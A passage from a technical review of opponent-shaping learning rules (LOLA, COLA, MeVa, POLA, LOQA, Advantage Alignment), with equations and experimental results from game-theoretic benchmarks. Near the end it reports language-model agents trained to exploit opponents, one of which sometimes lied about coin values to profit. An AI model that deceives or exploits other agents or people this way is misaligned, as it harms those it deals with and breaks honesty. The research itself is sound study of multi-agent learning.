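Without the denominators, this would be LOLA's update. LOLA pulls $x$ towards zero by $2\alpha^2 x$, which overshoots badly when $\alpha$ is large. The denominator keeps the pull below $x$ itself. Each method multiplies the squared distance from the origin by a fixed factor at every step:

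| Method | Factor per step | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookAhead | $1 - \alpha^2 + \alpha^4$ | 0.990 | 13 |
| LOLA | $1 - 3\alpha^2 + 4\alpha^4$ | 0.970 | 53 |
| Competitive gradient descent | $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ | 0.990 | 0.20 |
| Linear consistent update | $(1+\alpha^2)/(1+2\alpha^2)^2$ | 0.971 | 0.06 |

At the low rate, consistency makes almost no difference to LOLA. At the high rate, LOLA diverges, while the consistent update converges very quickly. Willi and colleagues proved that the consistent update converges at every rate, and faster as the rate rises, whereas LOLA and SOS diverge whenever $\alpha > 1$. LOLA already diverges when $\alpha$ is above about 0.87, because its factor then exceeds 1. Competitive gradient descent also converges at every rate, so in this game the stability comes from correct prediction, and shaping makes convergence faster.

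Experiments with trained networks mostly support this. In the tandem game, COLA converged at rates of 0.8 and 1, while LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA did not. However, COLA did not converge to the equilibria, as the algebra predicts. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. At a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates.

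In the Ultimatum game, player 1 can offer a fair split of \$10 or keep \$8 and offer \$2. Player 2 always accepts the fair split but can reject the unfair one, which leaves both players with nothing. A fair offer pays player 1 more only if player 2 would accept the unfair one less than $5/8$ of the time, so player 2 can gain by becoming more likely to refuse. At a rate of 0.2, every method Willi and colleagues tried ended in the unfair split. At a rate of 5, only COLA consistently reached the fair split, which is worse for player 1 by \$3.

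The result in Chicken is weaker evidence about the effect of consistency. COLA agents swerved at high look-ahead rates, but so did exact LOLA agents, which mispredict each other, and competitive gradient descent agents, which do no shaping.

In the IPD at $\alpha = 1$, COLA agents came close to the lowest possible total loss. Willi and colleagues write in their introduction that COLA "does not find tit-for-tat", but in their results section they call the agents' strategy "qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat", though noisier. Both descriptions can be true if the agents reciprocate, but unreliably.

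The consistency of these agents is also doubtful. The remaining error in the equations was 1.06, far below the 381 of fourth-order LOLA but much higher than COLA's error in most other games. At a rate of 0.03, COLA's error was 0.16 while ordinary LOLA's was only 0.002, so the trained networks were less consistent than the rule they were meant to correct. An IPD policy has only five parameters, and Willi and colleagues leave scaling COLA to deep reinforcement learning for future work.

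### Looking further ahead with meta-value learning

COLA corrects the prediction of the opponent's next step, but it still looks only one step ahead and holds the agent's own policy fixed while predicting. It also inherits a timing problem that Letcher and colleagues pointed out in LOLA. LOLA treats the opponent's next step as a response to the parameters the agent is currently choosing, but the opponent cannot see those until the step after.

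Meta-value learning, or MeVa, deals with all three by judging a pair of policies by everything that follows from it. Cooijmans and colleagues work with returns, which agents maximise. Let $x$ stand for both agents' parameters and $f_i(x)$ for agent $i$'s return. The meta-value is

$$V_i(x) = f_i(x) + \gamma V_i(x'), \qquad x'_i = x_i + \alpha \nabla_i V_i(x).$$

$V$ is the current return plus the discounted returns at all later learning steps. The discount rate $\gamma$ applies to learning steps and is separate from the one inside the IPD. Each agent does gradient ascent on its own $V$, and $V$ is defined using those same updates, so the rule is consistent. With $\gamma = 0$, the rule becomes naive learning.

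The definition is circular, because $V$ depends on a path that depends on the gradient of $V$. MeVa therefore trains a neural network $\hat V$ to approximate it. Starting from random policies, the agents follow the gradient of the current $\hat V$ for a number of steps. At each step $t$, the network's error is

$$\delta_i = f_i(x^{(t)}) + \gamma \hat V_i(x^{(t+1)}) - \hat V_i(x^{(t)}),$$

and training reduces the sum of the squared errors, using a slowly updated copy of the network for the middle term. Then the process repeats with new policies. COLA's networks output whole updates, whereas this one outputs a single number per agent and gets the update by differentiating it. If the opponent uses some other learning rule, the path simply includes the opponent's real steps.

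Cooijmans and colleagues use the Logistic Game, where each policy is one number, to show the value of looking far ahead. The game has two stable fixed points. Both players prefer the same one, but neither can profitably move towards it alone. Naive learners go to whichever is nearer. LOLA only slightly enlarged the region that leads to the better point, and raising its look-ahead rate hardly helped. COLA enlarged the region considerably but overshot the point at higher rates, much as it does in the tandem game. With $\gamma$ above 0.9, MeVa reached the better point from every starting position in the area surveyed.

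In the IPD, two MeVa agents earned −1.05 each, about the same as two LOLA agents. Against a naive learner, MeVa earned −0.55 and its opponent earned −2.00, roughly the returns if the naive learner always cooperated and MeVa cooperated half the time. MeVa extorts the naive learner with a policy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner but keeps nearly all of the gain for MeVa. The naive learner ends up no better off than under mutual defection. In the same tournament, returns were much more even when LOLA played the naive learner, with LOLA earning −1.36 and the naive learner −1.38.

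LOLA earned slightly more than MeVa when the two played each other, −1.03 to −1.15. The paper's text describes MeVa as slightly extorting LOLA, but the returns and their caption show the reverse. MeVa's longer lookahead helped more in Chicken, where two MeVa agents averaged −0.08 and two LOLA agents averaged −1.64.

In these experiments, MeVa agents had information about their opponents that an agent would not usually have. Cooijmans and colleagues trained separate models for different kinds of opponent, so each agent in effect knew what kind of learner it was facing. It could also read all of the opponent's parameters. That is manageable with five-parameter policies, but for larger policies $\hat V$ would have to take entire neural networks as input. Training was delicate even in the IPD. $\hat V$ had to be trained for many values of $\gamma$ at once, and when it was trained only for $\gamma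 = 0.95$, the agents ended up defecting.

MeVa does not eliminate arrogance either. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that, like LOLA, it fails to preserve a game's Nash equilibria. They add that the practical meaning of $\gamma$ changes with the learning rate and with how the policies are encoded. To address this, they suggest borrowing POLA's approach of measuring an update by how much it changes behaviour.

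## POLA: updates that depend on behaviour and not on parameters

LOLA, SOS and COLA all compute their updates from gradients in parameter space. But the outcome of a game depends on the players' behaviour, and many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of LOLA's trouble with neural networks to this dependence on parameters, so POLA measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour.

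### How the encoding changes a gradient step

Suppose a policy is a single probability of cooperating, $p$. It can be written as $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds into a probability, or as $p = \sigma(2\varphi)$. Both forms can express the same policies, and they give the same policy when $\varphi = \theta/2$. The slope of the loss in $\varphi$ is twice the slope in $\theta$, so a gradient step moves $\varphi$ twice as far as it would move $\theta$. Since $\theta = 2\varphi$, that step is four times as large when measured in $\theta$.

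For LOLA, this changes the balance between the two parts of the step as well as the speed of learning. If both agents use the second encoding, the naive part grows fourfold and the shaping part grows sixteenfold, because the shaping part also contains the opponent's predicted step.

Dividing the learning rate and the look-ahead rate by four would undo this change, but no choice of rates can undo an encoding that mixes parameters together. Zhao and colleagues tested such an encoding in the IPD. Normally, each of an agent's five parameters sets the log-odds of cooperating in one state. In the new encoding, adding 1 to the parameter for the state where the agent has just cooperated and its opponent has defected also lowers the log-odds in the other four states by 2. The change is invertible, so every policy is still available.

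LOLA never found tit-for-tat with this encoding. With the usual payoffs, its agents cooperated 96% of the time after being exploited and almost never otherwise. This happens because, algebraically, a gradient step that lowers the other four cooperation probabilities together tends to raise this one.

### The proximal update

POLA builds on the proximal operator, which chooses a new point by trading off a lower loss against the distance moved:

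$$\operatorname{prox}_{\lambda f}(v) = \arg\min_x \Big( f(x) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|x-v\|^2 \Big).$$

If we replace $f$ with its linear approximation at $v$, the solution is $v - \lambda\nabla f(v)$, an ordinary gradient step. Gradient descent therefore already penalises distance, but it measures it between parameters.

POLA measures it between policies, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a state where the old policy cooperates with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $q$, this is

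$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero only when $p = q$. With one probability and a heavy penalty $\beta$, the minimum is at about $q = p - p(1-p)L'(p)/\beta$. It makes no difference whether the programmer wrote $\sigma(\theta)$ or $\sigma(2\varphi)$.

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that parameters $\theta$ produce, and $D$ for the divergence averaged over states. In ideal POLA, agent 1 chooses

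$$\theta^{1\prime} = \arg\min_{\vartheta^1}\Big( L^1\big(\pi_{\vartheta^1}, \pi_{\theta^{2\prime}(\vartheta^1)}\big) + \beta_{\text{out}}\, D(\pi_{\theta^1}\|\pi_{\vartheta^1})\Big),$$

where it predicts that agent 2 will respond with

$$\theta^{2\prime}(\vartheta^1) = \arg\min_{\vartheta^2}\Big( L^2(\pi_{\vartheta^1}, \pi_{\vartheta^2}) + \beta_{\text{in}}\, D(\pi_{\theta^2}\|\pi_{\vartheta^2})\Big).$$

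Agent 1 still shapes agent 2, because each candidate $\vartheta^1$ leads to a different response.

These minimisation problems depend on the parameters only through the policies they produce. Two agents that behave alike therefore face the same problems, and they reach the same new behaviour if each problem has a unique best policy. More than one parameter setting may produce that policy. Requiring a unique minimum in the parameters would exclude neural networks, where swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the policy.

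Exact LOLA is the special case in which squared distances between parameters replace both divergences and linear approximations replace both losses. Agent 2's response is then a naive gradient step, and agent 1's update is a gradient step that differentiates through that response.

POLA does not fix the faults that SOS and COLA address. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not consistent, since each agent still predicts an opponent that does no shaping, and they do not prove that it converges. It also leaves equilibria. In the tandem game the parameters are pedal forces, which are already behaviour, so the squared difference in force can serve as the divergence. Solving the two minimisations shows that POLA agents come to rest at a total force of

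$$s = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta_{\text{in}}} + \frac{1}{\beta_{\text{in}}^2},$$

whereas the equilibria have $s = 1$. With $\beta_{\text{in}} = 5$, the counterpart of $\alpha = 0.1$, the agents stop at 1.24 with an average loss of about 0.30. LOLA agents end up at $4/9$ and linear consistent agents at 0.2.

### Two approximations and their cost

Solving the nested problems exactly is usually intractable. In *outer POLA*, agent 1 predicts a single naive gradient step by agent 2, as in LOLA. But it takes many small steps on its own problem until it converges, recalculating agent 2's response at each step. This method needs exact losses, and its prediction still depends on how agent 2's policy is parameterised.

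POLA-DiCE is for games where agents have to estimate losses from sampled play. It is named after DiCE, a technique for estimating higher derivatives from samples. Agent 1 simulates a few penalised steps by agent 2, takes one step of its own by differentiating through them, and repeats. In the main experiments, it took 200 steps per update and simulated two steps by agent 2 for each, with a fresh batch of 2,000 games for every step by either agent. One POLA update therefore took 600 batches, or 1.2 million simulated games, compared with two batches for LOLA. Zhao and colleagues let LOLA make many more updates, so POLA used only 1.5 times as many games overall. They also tried reusing games across agent 1's steps to save computation, but the agents then learned reciprocity much less reliably.

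### Experiments

The first experiment used the IPD with one round of memory and exact losses. Each agent's reward was $cf/2$, where $c$ is the number of cooperators, minus 1 if the agent cooperated. At $f = 4/3$ this is the usual IPD up to scaling. A lower $f$ makes cooperation harder to sustain. With $\gamma = 0.96$ and $f = 1.1$, cooperating benefits an agent only if the opponent's probability of cooperating is at least 0.85 higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. At $f = 1.6$, the required difference is only 0.26.

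Zhao and colleagues ran each setting 20 times with tuned learning rates. These are the average probabilities of cooperating at $f = 1.33$, with the agent's own last move written first:

| Method and encoding | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA, five log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
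| LOLA, mixed parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, five log-odds | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, mixed parameters | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

When a policy is encoded as five log-odds, LOLA learns tit-for-tat more exactly than POLA does. From a near-random start, a large enough LOLA step in this encoding always moves the policy towards copying the opponent's last move, so LOLA's early success was partly due to a convenient encoding. LOLA also did well with neural networks at $f = 1.6$, where the temptation to defect is weaker.

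POLA has the advantage of reciprocating in all three encodings, though not equally firmly. The neural-network agents cooperated 45% of the time after being exploited. Zhao and colleagues still counted this as tit-for-tat because their definition allowed any rate below 65%.

In the second experiment, recurrent networks played the IPD with access to the whole history of the game. Over 10 seeds, POLA agents came close to the best joint reward but defected against an opponent that always defected. LOLA agents sometimes learned reciprocity but often settled on defection, and trying eight inner learning rates did not fix this.

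Results in the Coin Game were similar. POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative reward of 1/3 per step, while LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin. LOLA did much worse here than in the original LOLA paper, but Zhao and colleagues say the two results are not comparable, partly because the original code always gave the red agent the coin when both agents reached it at the same time.

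POLA should be especially useful when an agent cannot see its opponent's parameters and has to fit a model to its moves. The choice of how to encode that model is arbitrary, but LOLA's update depends on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping the agents' own policies as five log-odds and changing only the encoding of the opponent model. LOLA agents still reciprocated when the model was a neural network, so LOLA's trouble with neural networks seems to come mainly from using one for the agent's own policy. With a mixed-parameter model, however, LOLA agents cooperated only 23% of the time after mutual cooperation. POLA agents reciprocated with all three models. In the recurrent-network experiments, POLA also worked with models fitted to sampled moves, though slightly less well in the Coin Game.

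### A less favourable test

In 2026, Lee and colleagues entered LOLA and POLA in round-robin tournaments. They first confirmed that their outer POLA matched the original code to within $10^{-9}$, and reproduced the one-step IPD results. For the tournaments, they gave both methods opponent models fitted to observed moves. Each pairing played 128 "lifetimes" of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. Players started each lifetime with new policies and learned between matches. Lee and colleagues scored entrants on rewards over the whole lifetime, rescaled so that the best entrant in each game scored 1 and the worst 0.

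| Game | LOLA | POLA | LOLA, self-play | POLA, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 0.659 | 0.386 | 0.428 | 0.058 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.350 | 0.708 | – | – |
| Chicken | 0.690 | 0.005 | 0.516 | 0.079 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.868 | 0.925 | 0.554 | 0.782 |
| Mean | 0.642 | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.306 |

POLA's lower average comes entirely from the IPD and Chicken. Lee and colleagues do not report an experiment that separates the possible causes, but their settings and other results narrow them down.

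Short lifetimes are unlikely to be the main reason for POLA's low scores against most opponents. In this IPD, each player earned 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Against a naive learner, POLA averaged 3.75 per round over the whole lifetime and left the learner with 1.26, so it must have learned to exploit its opponent quickly. LOLA earned 2.90 against the same learner. Against six of its other seven opponents, POLA earned between 1.09 and 1.59, close to the payoff for mutual defection. The pattern was the same in Chicken, where POLA exploited the naive learner but mostly crashed into other shapers, so arrogance seems a more likely explanation than slow learning.

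The step sizes may have contributed. Lee and colleagues rescaled POLA's original settings to each game's range of payoffs, and Zhao and colleagues had never tested POLA on Chicken. In the IPD, however, LOLA and POLA assumed the same step size for the opponent. They differed in how far they moved their own policies, because LOLA took one gradient step while POLA took up to 5,000 small steps with a fairly weak penalty.

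The quality of the opponent model therefore matters. In the tournament, each agent saw 20 rounds between updates and adjusted its model with a single small gradient step after every match but the first. In the recurrent-network experiments of Zhao and colleagues, agents saw 400,000 games of 50 rounds between updates. An outdated model can mislead a LOLA agent for one step, whereas a POLA agent optimises its policy against that model. Outdated models and the assumption that the opponent is a naive learner are probably the largest part of the explanation, since POLA did very well when that assumption was true.

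The tournament also did little to test POLA's main strength. Both entrants used one-round policies with a separate probability for each state, and LOLA's encoding already works well in that setting. Neither entered the Coin Game, where policies were neural networks.

### Shaping without the opponent's parameters

Several later methods avoid the encoding of the opponent's policy by not differentiating through its parameters at all. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume instead that the opponent prefers actions that bring it higher returns. If $Q^2(s,b)$ is the return that agent 2 can expect after action $b$ in state $s$, its assumed policy is

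$$\hat\pi^2(b \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

Agent 1's behaviour affects these returns. If agent 1 defects more often after agent 2 defects, agent 2's return from defecting falls, and so does the predicted probability that agent 2 will defect. Agent 1 can estimate this effect from ordinary sampled games, without second derivatives or simulated learning steps. Agent 1's own update is still a parameter gradient, so LOQA removes the encoding problem only for the opponent.

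In the 3 × 3 Coin Game, LOQA agents earned about 0.3 per step against each other, where full cooperation earns 0.35. They earned −0.05 against an agent that always defects, and POLA agents earned −0.03. Training took two hours for LOQA and eight for POLA. On larger grids, all three LOQA runs met the strictest standard up to 6 × 6 and two did at 7 × 7, while no POLA run met it above 3 × 3. However, Aghajohari and colleagues set that standard knowing how well LOQA did, and they did not retune POLA for the larger grids.

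Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify the idea further. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in that state. Where standard reinforcement learning weights an action by the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$, Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

The sum measures how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far. The rule builds in reciprocity by making agent 1 favour actions that help agent 2 when the game has gone well, and actions that hurt agent 2 when it has gone badly. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form, but only for an opponent whose policy is encoded in a particular way.

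They also state that the rule preserves Nash equilibria. This is clear for two tit-for-tat players, whose advantages are all zero while they cooperate, but it does not seem to hold for equilibria with random play. Suppose both players in Chicken choose at random in the equilibrium proportions, regardless of earlier moves. A player whose opponent has just swerved has a positive past advantage, so the extra term pushes that player towards swerving next, away from the equilibrium.

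Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the IPD and matched LOQA in the Coin Game. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a seven-player game in which apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the best of 10 trained agents scored 1.63, and no baseline exceeded 0.94.

The IPD results have been hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues obtained LOQA's published policy on one of three seeds with the paper's settings and on none of three with the released code's settings. Advantage Alignment failed on all six seeds, but this is weaker evidence because they had to rebuild the experiment without released code or published payoffs. They left both methods out of the tournaments. Aghajohari and colleagues had themselves noticed that LOQA agents became less likely to retaliate once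 training games consisted only of cooperation.

A rule called DUOS won the tournaments, both overall and in self-play. Lee and colleagues had trained it by trial and error instead of deriving it. It uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience, which includes the opponent's visible moves. In the IPD, it got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds. When they replayed those lifetimes with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1%, so the cooperation came from how DUOS changed its behaviour over time. In the Coin Game, though, the trained rule was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no shaping.

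### Language-model agents

Differentiating through an opponent's learning step is impractical for language models, because the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues avoid this by letting a shaping agent learn from experience how its opponent changes. The opponent updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only after five, and its prompt includes a running count of past outcomes. Shapers built on a two-billion-parameter model steered naive learners into exploitable behaviour in the IPD, Matching Pennies and Chicken.

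*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used Advantage Alignment to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to cooperate instead. In the IPD, the agents averaged 2.96 per round. Without the alignment term they averaged 1.0, the reward for mutual defection. In a harder game, two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins, each worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. Neither knows at first who values them more. Aligned agents averaged 41.6 each and greedy agents averaged 27.5, while the highest possible average was 50.

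Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit fixed opponents in the coin-sharing game. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, learned to profit, sometimes by lying about who valued the coins more. Training against an aligned agent led to cooperation instead.

Training still required access to the other agent's rewards, although the trained agents did not need it. Training was also unreliable. Two of eight seeds ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs ended up producing malformed text.
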